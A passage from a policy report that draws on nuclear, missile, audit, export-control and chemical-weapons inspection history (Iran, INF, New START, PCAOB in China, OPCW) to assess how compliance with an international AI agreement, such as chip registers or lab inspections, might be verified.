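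The US Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, contains all the measures in the model protocol but adds a national security exclusion. The United States can keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance, and from places and information connected with them, and it alone decides what qualifies. Under managed access, the host must still help inspectors answer their questions, but this exclusion lets the United States refuse the visit. The exclusion does little harm in a treaty that permits American nuclear weapons, but it would do much more in an AI agreement that limited both countries.

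### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran has been the hardest test of the inspection system. Under a 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, it limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

The Iran nuclear deal set a limit of 24 days on delays in access to suspicious sites. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared location, it and Iran had 14 days to settle the agency's concerns. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had 3 days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States and its European partners could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site. Supporters replied that traces of uranium would survive, which was a good answer for enrichment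 but a weaker one for weapons design work done on computers.

Iran also got a say in who came. It agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with. That ruled out Americans, but the IAEA could send people of other nationalities.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra inspection measures. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its ordinary safeguards agreement. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

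Inspections stopped completely after the attacks. Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on steps for resuming them, but Iran's foreign minister warned that the arrangement would be void if old UN sanctions returned, according to China Daily's *Iran, IAEA agree to resume nuke inspections*. The sanctions returned later that month. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board this autumn that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station.

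The most worrying gap concerns Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should verify such material every month, but they have not been able to since the June 2025 attacks. Grossi has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

Iran and Western governments blame each other for the disruption to inspections. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran answered that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learned confidential, according to Associated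 Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect.

Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit. It is still easy to understand why Iran fears inspection, since a report locating the missing uranium would give any government with access to it a target. A register of AI chips would raise the same fear.

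### What carries over to AI

In some ways, chips suit this kind of accounting better than uranium does. The Oxford Martin School argues that they are easier to control than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, because they are physical. They also come in whole units with serial numbers. If an auditor counts 9,998 chips where the register lists 10,000, the gap can't be put down to material stuck in the pipes, as it might be with uranium. Inspectors could use seals and cameras to monitor a room of idle chips, much as they do with a store of plutonium.

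The H100-equivalent also serves roughly the same purpose as the effective kilogram, by giving more weight to more capable hardware. But better training methods let the same chips produce a stronger model over time, while the explosive potential of a kilogram of enriched uranium stays the same. The parties would therefore have to revise their limits regularly, reopening negotiations each time.

Counting chips also proves less than counting plutonium, because chips can do banned work without leaving their racks, while a country that wants to make a bomb from civilian plutonium has to remove it from where inspectors expect to find it. The Oxford Martin School judges that AI agreements resembling earlier deals on civil nuclear energy are about as verifiable as those deals were. It thinks that rules about what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious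 effort.

The nuclear method suits software least of all. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a stockpile 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights to a hidden server leaves the original in place and the accounts unchanged. Auditors could try to control the places where the model can run, but they could not inventory copies as the IAEA inventories fuel.

The political bargain behind nuclear inspection is harder still to transfer to AI. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow agreed that other countries should accept inspection, and they had things to offer in return. In an AI agreement, the two powers making the bargain would be Washington and Beijing, which would also be the main parties under inspection. Neither needs the other's permission to use AI. Each also has a veto in the Security Council, so an inspectorate could not usefully report either of them there.

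*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how far a treaty would have to depart from the NPT. It would create an agency modeled partly on the IAEA, with a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the Security Council would always have seats, but they could not veto short-notice inspections. A simple majority of eight votes could send inspectors into China or the United States against that country's will. Baruch also wanted to remove the veto, but Moscow refused.

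The draft also copies the NPT's exchange of technology for inspection by letting only members own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make them. That would be a strong incentive for a country that has to import its chips, but the United States already has what the draft would offer, and China is building its own. The draft also notes that the IAEA was more than a decade old when the NPT gave it its main job, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start from nothing.

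Washington and Moscow did eventually accept inspectors from each other, but under separate treaties on missiles, in which both had weapons to give up.

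## How did Washington and Moscow come to admit each other's inspectors?

American and Soviet officers began inspecting each other's missile sites in July 1988, without going through an international agency. The United States had proposed on-site inspection in arms talks for more than thirty years, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the Pentagon agency that sent the American teams. Moscow refused for most of that time, and when it finally agreed, several American agencies were alarmed.

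### Why Moscow rejected Open Skies in 1955

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange maps of all their military installations and let each other photograph the sites from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this "Open Skies" plan an "espionage plot", as History's *Eisenhower presents his open skies plan* recounts.

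He had some reason to. Soviet officials could already learn a good deal about American bases from published maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, while American bomber crews had poor maps of Soviet territory. Equal rights to fly would therefore have given the United States far more new information, including the location of targets. According to the Cold War Museum, photographs would also have shown that Soviet forces were much weaker than Moscow claimed. There was no arms agreement for the flights to verify, so Moscow would have had to give up its secrecy before negotiating reductions.

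The United States photographed Soviet territory anyway, flying U-2 spy planes over it from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960, which led to the cancellation of a summit in Paris, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Satellites soon replaced the planes, and in 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" each used to monitor the other. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside them. The arms treaties of the 1970s limited launchers because counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow still refused, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explained.

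### What had changed by 1986

By the mid-1980s, satellites had exposed much of what Khrushchev had wanted to hide. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, wanted deep arms cuts, and no American president could get those through the Senate without inspections. Savranskaya and Blanton describe a process of "nuclear learning" that began in the 1970s in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which Soviet officials first tried to conceal, strengthened the case for openness at home.

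The first result was the Stockholm accord of September 1986, between the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries. It covered military exercises in Europe, which each side feared might hide preparations for an attack. Countries had to give 42 days' notice of large exercises and invite foreign observers to those with more than 17,000 troops. A country with doubts could send four officers to inspect, and the host could not refuse. Harahan counts only five such inspections in 1987, one of them American.

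The inspections were a modest start, since inspectors only watched troops and tanks in the field for a couple of days and did not visit weapons factories. But Moscow had accepted foreign officers on Soviet soil without a right to refuse them.

### Seismometers and a shared nuclear test

A private arrangement had already put American scientists near a Soviet nuclear test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. That July the Americans began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the Soviet site. Moscow had suspended its nuclear tests, and when it resumed them in 1987 the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each explosion. They still learned how seismic waves travelled through the local rock.

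That mattered because the Reagan administration suspected Moscow of breaking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Analysts estimated the size of a test, Y, from the strength of its seismic signal, m, using a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

The constant a depends on the rock. Kazakhstan's old, hard rock carries seismic waves better than Nevada's, so a Soviet test produced a stronger signal than an American test of the same size. If a was 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan and b was 0.75, an analyst using the Nevada formula would overestimate the size of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like a violation.

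The governments took this up themselves in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Washington preferred to use a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Moscow preferred seismic measurements from a distance, so the teams used both methods and compared the results. In 1990 the two countries agreed on inspection rules for the 1974 treaty, which took effect that December.

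Amodo cites the experiment as a model for AI verification. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could attach the same network tap to a cluster in each country, run known jobs, and measure how often the tap misidentifies them. Neither government would have to accept a limit on AI first.

### Washington's second thoughts

The joint nuclear tests came a few months after the most important agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

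In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place". Moscow's acceptance surprised the Americans, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019). When Secretary of State George Shultz raised verification in Moscow that April, Gorbachev offered to go further than Washington was prepared to.

American officials now had to consider allowing Soviet inspectors into American factories. The president's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, said in August that the prospect was dividing the intelligence agencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that one plan under discussion would have let each side carry out challenge inspections at two hours' notice and station six teams of 100 inspectors in the other country.

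Some hard-liners had seen the demand for strict inspections as a way to make Moscow reject a treaty, Time reported that September, while the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies worried that Moscow would accept. The idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall", a Pentagon official told the magazine. American negotiators then limited their proposal for challenge inspections to a few facilities. The administration said that a worldwide ban made the broader right unnecessary, since there would be no factories or launch sites left to inspect. This was partly true. Under a total ban, one missile found anywhere proves a violation, so nobody has to establish how many there are, but somebody still has to find that one.

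The two sides were still haggling in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact to ‘Tilt’ to Stiff Verification* reported that Moscow wanted some checks that were more intrusive than Washington and its allies would permit, and that the allies feared espionage at the bases in Western Europe. Carlucci said negotiators had instructions to adopt the tougher proposal wherever they disagreed. Moscow also agreed that each side could monitor the other's missile plants. A US official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* said Moscow had expected the Americans to drop the idea rather than admit Soviet inspectors, but that the American proposal was serious.

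American and Chinese officials who demand access to each other's AI companies today may also be counting on a refusal, so their demands are weak evidence of what they would accept in return.

### What the 1987 treaty allowed

The two governments first exchanged data on the numbers, locations and technical features of their missiles, then updated it every six months. Inspectors could visit only the sites listed in this data, including some that had closed.

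| Type of inspection | Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the first declaration | Within 60 days from 1 July 1988; 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones |
| Elimination | Watch the host destroy its missiles | Until none were left, within three years |
| Close-out | Confirm that missile work at a site had ended | After the host declared it finished |
| Short-notice | Check that missiles had not returned | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five |
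| Factory gate | Check that a plant was not shipping banned missiles | Up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in each country, for up to 13 years |

Each country could make 185 short-notice visits over the life of the inspection system. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a team had at most ten members, the host had to get them to the site within nine hours, and they could normally stay for up to 24 hours. Escorts stayed with them throughout.

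Hosting Soviet inspectors was as much work as inspecting. The Pentagon's new agency expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for both jobs. The director of the FBI chose one of the agency's three deputy directors, who handled counter-intelligence. General Roland Lajoie, who ran the agency, told reporters in Utah that American escorts would accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

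By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The inspectors had confirmed that the declared missiles were gone but could not rule out hidden ones. The CIA's deputy director had told senators this in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. In 1990 East Germany disclosed a small stock of SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. Moscow had supplied them before the signing and had not told the Americans. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The inspectors had missed these missiles because none were at declared Soviet sites.

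### The monitors at Votkinsk and Magna

A factory in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned. It still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that was allowed. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages and left the plant by rail in similar canisters. An American team therefore had to make sure that no canister marked as an SS-25 contained an SS-20.

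The Americans could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence, but they could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history. They told the banned SS-20 from the SS-25 by the length of its second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors could weigh and measure railcars big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could pick a canister, have it opened and look inside. They also had the right to use an X-ray scanner, CargoScan, to measure the second stage through the canister wall.

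In return, Soviet inspectors watched the Hercules company's rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, which had made motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. At first, they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether cargo was large enough to be a Pershing first stage. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the plant's gates. The inspectors gave talks to local clubs, and the US government built them apartments with a swimming pool and a tennis court.

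The scanner at Votkinsk caused the worst dispute. It was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the Americans arrived. That March, Soviet officials sent three railcars out of the compound unscanned. The Americans looked inside the first canister and inspected the other two cars by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, and the two governments sent experts to the plant. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* traces the dispute to a disagreement over whether the scanner was ready for use. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk, later under another treaty, until December 2009.

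The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. Washington later accused Russia of developing a new missile that violated the treaty, and withdrew from it in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Even if the inspections had continued, inspectors would have had no right to look for the new missile at undeclared sites.

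### Counting warheads, from START to New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers, and let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried. The two countries needed a way to do this without revealing what a warhead looked like.

In 1989, Soviet and American scientists had tested one possible tool, a radiation detector, aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reported that readings at the launch tube revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The detector could probably have identified them from four metres away, but it gave no detailed information about the warhead's design.

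New START, which took effect in 2011, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each to make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host then opened the missile's nose and showed them the warheads under covers, so that they could count the warheads but not study them. If inspectors suspected that an object declared non-nuclear was really a warhead, they could check it with a radiation detector.

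One missile per visit is a small sample, but it can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose a country had 400 missiles and secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. Ten random choices would have a 65% chance of including at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.9^10), and at ten choices a year, the chance would reach 96% after three years. Sampling works because loading a missile takes time and the extra warheads are useful only if they stay on it.

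The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying that the United States was obstructing Russian ones, SpaceWar reported. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, complaining that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them.

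Russia said it would keep to the limits, but satellites could not show how many warheads were under a nose cone. The American government could conclude only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification, but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover China, which refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage".

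Nothing has replaced it. Before meeting Putin and Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump told Fox News that inspections in all three countries were possible but did not say clearly whether he would insist on them, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported. On 19 November the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention arms reduction talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported.

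### If inspectors could count warheads, can they check work logs?

An AI Frontiers commentary relies on this history to argue for whole-lab inspection: if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, "they can certainly check worklogs in Silicon Valley ...".

The record partly supports using arms control as a precedent for an AI agreement. Washington and Moscow inspected each other for decades, despite their hostility and even while the Soviet Union was collapsing. They started before their best equipment was ready, using a measuring tape at Magna and occasionally looking inside a canister at Votkinsk. An AI agreement might likewise begin with simple checks while engineers finished the network taps, though inspecting a work log is very different from inspecting a warhead.

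| | What inspectors check | How often | What they learn about the host's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Missiles, launchers and large cargo leaving a plant | 10 to 20 short-notice visits a year, plus a constant watch at one plant | Mostly outside dimensions |
| New START | Missiles, bombers and the number of warheads | Up to 18 visits a year | Very little, because covers hide the warheads |
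| AI chip register | Chips, serial numbers and racks | Repeated visits to random samples | Size and layout of the cluster |
| Whole-lab inspection | Whether research followed the rules | Every working day | Training methods, results and failed ideas |

Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile to check a declaration of three, but whether an experiment counts as banned research can depend on its purpose, as in the hypothetical Shenzhen inspection. Logs have one advantage in that they record past activity, while inspecting a missile doesn't show what it was carrying last month. That advantage disappears if the host can edit the logs or run the work elsewhere.

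Eighteen visits a year, or one about every 20 days, is often enough to catch an overloaded missile, but a small AI experiment on eight chips can be over in four days. Whole-lab inspection therefore needs inspectors on site all the time, as at Votkinsk, but inside the building.

Whole-lab AI inspections would differ from the American and Soviet ones most in how much inspectors could see. American and Soviet negotiators spent years designing checks that let inspectors confirm one fact and hid the rest, using covers, a locked factory and an X-ray machine that measured a single missile stage. Both countries also already knew how to build missiles and warheads, so a leak would have done limited harm. Inspecting a whole AI lab would show a rival methods it might use to catch up.

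The closest AI equivalent of the Votkinsk monitors would be a team at the gate of a chip factory, counting the chips that leave without seeing how the factory makes them. Limits on the links between server racks would follow the same principle. The missile treaties are good evidence that rivals could accept checks like these, but much weaker evidence that they would let inspectors see their code.

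They are also weak evidence of how well inspectors would do in a country with strong reasons to cheat. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a sceptical commentary on the INF Treaty, argued that the real deterrent to cheating was the lack of a motive, because Moscow could replace the banned missiles with long-range ones it was still free to build. A country that stopped training frontier AI models would have no such substitute.

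## When has China admitted foreign inspectors?

China took no part in the missile inspections, and under its voluntary nuclear offer it decides which sites the IAEA may inspect. It has given foreigners more access in other fields. American officials inspect Chinese accounting firms and visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods, and an international agency inspects Chinese chemical plants. In 2021 China also admitted a World Health Organization mission to Wuhan, which soon led to a dispute over access.

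### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

Any company that sells shares in the United States must publish accounts that an outside accounting firm has audited. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect those firms, wherever they are based. Its inspectors judge whether a firm did an audit properly by reading its "work papers", which record the invoices, bank balances and contracts the firm checked. They do not audit the company again.

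The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade China kept it out. The law firm DLA Piper (2022) reports that Chinese authorities cited state secrets laws. Work papers might describe an oil company's reserves or name a telecoms operator's military customers. Beijing also objected in principle, and its securities law, as revised in 2019, bars foreign regulators from directly investigating or collecting evidence in China. The accounting firms faced conflicting demands from the two governments. In 2012 American regulators started proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest firms, and a ten-year stalemate followed, according to *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022).

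The United States lost patience with China's refusal to allow audit inspections after a fraud at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York. In April 2020 the company disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That August China reportedly offered a trial joint inspection of one state-owned company, according to Nicodemus (2020). Congress wanted more, and in December it passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred companies from trading on American markets if Chinese authorities blocked inspections of their auditors for three years running. The PCAOB formally found in December 2021 that China was blocking its inspections, which started the three-year count. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) estimated that shares worth about $1.5 trillion were at risk.

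The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August 2022 and described it rather differently. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three terms:

- The Americans alone choose which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- They see complete work papers and may keep what they need.
- They can interview, and take testimony from, anyone who worked on the audits.

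China's securities regulator instead stressed that the terms bound both sides equally, that the two would coordinate their plans in advance, and that the Americans would receive papers through Chinese regulators and question staff with Chinese officials taking part. The two accounts are mostly compatible. The Americans chose what to inspect, and Chinese officials provided the papers and access to staff. The PCAOB could therefore tell Congress it had complete access, and Beijing could say that no foreign regulator was acting alone.

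More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, from September to November. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says they began with five audits of types that Beijing had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. At each firm, they later added one audit in which it had done part of the work for another auditor. They added an eighth because one firm disclosed something new on the first day. It is much harder for a host to prepare when inspectors can change their sample during the visit.

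The PCAOB said Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. To test the promise about keeping documents, the inspectors asked for two batches, one midway and one at the end, and both arrived on time. They had given the Chinese regulator a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing, and finished taking testimony on 11 November. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. In a PCAOB statement (2022), its chair, Erica Williams, credited the leverage from the 2020 law. The Chinese news site TMTPost reported that the Chinese regulator welcomed the decision.

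The most sensitive companies could also keep their later audits from being inspected by delisting. Two weeks before the signing, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-controlled companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB could still examine audits from the years they were listed there.

The inspectors evidently saw real papers, because they reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Caixin's *U.S. Audit Watchdog Finds Deficiencies in First China Inspection* (2023) quotes the board as citing "unacceptable rates of deficiencies". A second round in 2023 covered about a dozen companies, including Tencent Music, Didi and NetEase, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. That November the board fined three Chinese firms a total of $7.9 million, mostly because staff had cheated in training exams.

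In September 2025 a PCAOB board member said in a speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, that inspections were in their fourth year and had produced critical findings at every firm. The speech also described a possible gap, because about 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year and most of them used auditors outside China. The protocol covers Chinese audit firms, so it does not help the PCAOB examine audits done by firms elsewhere.

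American suspicion has grown since. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, who chairs the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether inspectors had robust access, amid concern that China might be gaming the deal, according to Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. In October Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, became the first head of the agency to visit the mainland. He watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai, and the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards there, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement. The agreement has so far lasted four years, through a trade war and several rounds of chip controls.

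### Checking on the buyers of American goods

The US Commerce Department licenses exports that have both civilian and military uses. Its officers visit some of the buyers to check that a machine is where it should be and is being used as the licence allows. *Export Controls*, a January 2004 report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, said that China had long restricted these visits. It also said that the officers who did get in frequently failed to check the licence conditions and often lacked the training to do so.

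That April the two commerce ministries signed an understanding on how to conduct the visits. FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks* reported that Washington hoped it would lead to more high-technology exports. The prospect of those exports was Beijing's inducement. The terms are classified, but one publicly known condition is that the buyer must first obtain an End-User Statement, a certificate from China's Commerce Ministry. American exporters still have to obtain one for some licences, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

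The ministry controlled access in other ways too. In June 2007 Washington introduced a scheme under which trusted Chinese companies could receive controlled goods without individual licences if they agreed to on-site reviews. It approved the first five that October, before agreeing with Beijing on how the reviews would work. The same month, the Chinese ministry forbade anyone in China to host foreign officials for export control interviews or investigations without its permission. It also asked Washington to approve no more companies until the two sides had agreed terms. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that the one review the Americans had requested had been postponed, and that the American officer in Beijing knew of no procedures for conducting it. The companies' consent was not enough without their government's permission, and the same would be true of a Chinese laboratory's invitation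 to an American AI auditor.

For years, China faced few consequences for refusing US end-use checks on exported goods. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported that Nazak Nikakhtar, a former US Commerce Department official, said China's commerce ministry routinely "constrained" the checks. Another official, Kevin Kurland, said that by October 2022 the ministry had allowed none for more than two years.

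A US rule of 7 October 2022 exposed Chinese companies to trade restrictions if their government delayed American checks on them. *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, by the law firm Akin Gump, sets out the procedure (BIS is the Commerce Department's export control bureau). If officers could not complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, the bureau put the buyer on the Unverified List, which brings extra scrutiny. If another 60 days passed and the host government was to blame, the bureau would begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology. The bureau added 31 Chinese names to the Unverified List that day, and the second 60-day period began at once for everyone already on it.

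Chinese companies were soon contacting American officials to ask for inspections, Che reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Within two months a senior Commerce official saw a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) reports that Kurland later counted more than 130 completed checks in about a year. Companies benefited as the bureau took 33 names off the Unverified List in August 2023 and four Chinese ones in December, at least one of them state-owned, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023). But a check did not protect a company from other restrictions. Yangtze Memory, a chipmaker among the 31, went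 on the Entity List in December 2022 because Washington feared it would supply companies such as Huawei.

The checks cover very few shipments. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2026) gives combined yearly totals for China and Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Exports | Checks after shipment | Exports per check |
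|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

The number of checks nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the October 2022 rule came. The totals for 2021 and 2022 seem to conflict with Kurland's statement that China was allowing no checks. Part of the difference may come from Hong Kong, and part from checks that officials ordered but never made, which the table includes.

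At the 2024 rate, a buyer who diverted 100 shipments would have about a 1% chance of facing a check if officials chose shipments at random. The actual chance is higher because officials pick suspicious shipments. Still, the Inspector General found that 23 of the 642 checks from 2020 to 2024 had never taken place and that 76 had stayed open past the bureau's deadlines. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. China did not cause that failure, and an AI inspectorate could make the same mistakes with far more data to review.

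Advanced AI chips are harder to monitor. Under the January 2026 rules, which include the testing requirement that worries Beijing, Washington reviews sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case and forbids military use. Critics quoted in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) doubt that the bureau can tell where such chips end up or how they are used. A visit can confirm that a milling machine is in the right workshop, but it may not reveal that a chip in the right rack is being used remotely by someone elsewhere in the country.

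*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the American think tank IAPS, suggests cheaper ways to track where chips are. A trusted server can measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 km from the server. An auditor could also direct a live video tour of the data centre, though the operator might stage it or generate it with AI. IAPS suggests using these methods to decide when to send a person.

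The Fudan analysis also suggests how Chinese scholars regard American inspectors in data centres. It discusses a draft rule on chip exports, which Washington withdrew in March 2026. The analysts expected the rule to bring American officials into foreign data centres to look at servers and read operating logs. They thought this would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security, and turn its infrastructure into something like an American "enclave". China was not the country under inspection, but the objection would be at least as strong if it were.

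### Chemical inspectors, and the weapons Japan left behind

China already had a grievance against the United States when it accepted chemical weapons inspections. In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi and Chinese inspectors opened the containers with American advisers present and found none of the chemicals, but the United States did not apologise.

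China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, with a declaration that members must not abuse challenge inspections or use them to compromise security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. Membership exempted China's fast-growing chemical industry from the convention's limits on trade with non-members. The convention also requires any country that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to destroy them.

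Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague have checked that China dismantled its former weapons plants, and have made hundreds of visits to its military and industrial sites. The rules for commercial plants are fairly lenient. For plants that make the less dangerous chemicals, the host country gets five days' notice and the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors can ask for photographs and samples, but the host's staff usually take them while the inspectors watch.

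The number of these visits also has a ceiling. If a country declares N such plants, it can receive at most

3 + 0.05N

inspections a year, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 340 plants reaches the ceiling, and China has well over a thousand. With 1,000 plants and 20 visits, the average plant would wait 50 years for an inspector. A similar cap in an AI agreement would be tolerable for a few dozen large data centres but useless for thousands of small ones.

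Routine inspections have continued for more than 25 years, with interruptions during the pandemic, but they have not settled every doubt. In recent annual reports the US State Department has declined to certify that China complies with the convention, citing research on toxins and drug-like agents that could have military uses. This suspicion concerns the purpose of laboratory research, so a challenge inspection might not resolve it, and a search that found nothing would repeat the outcome of the *Yinhe* inspection.

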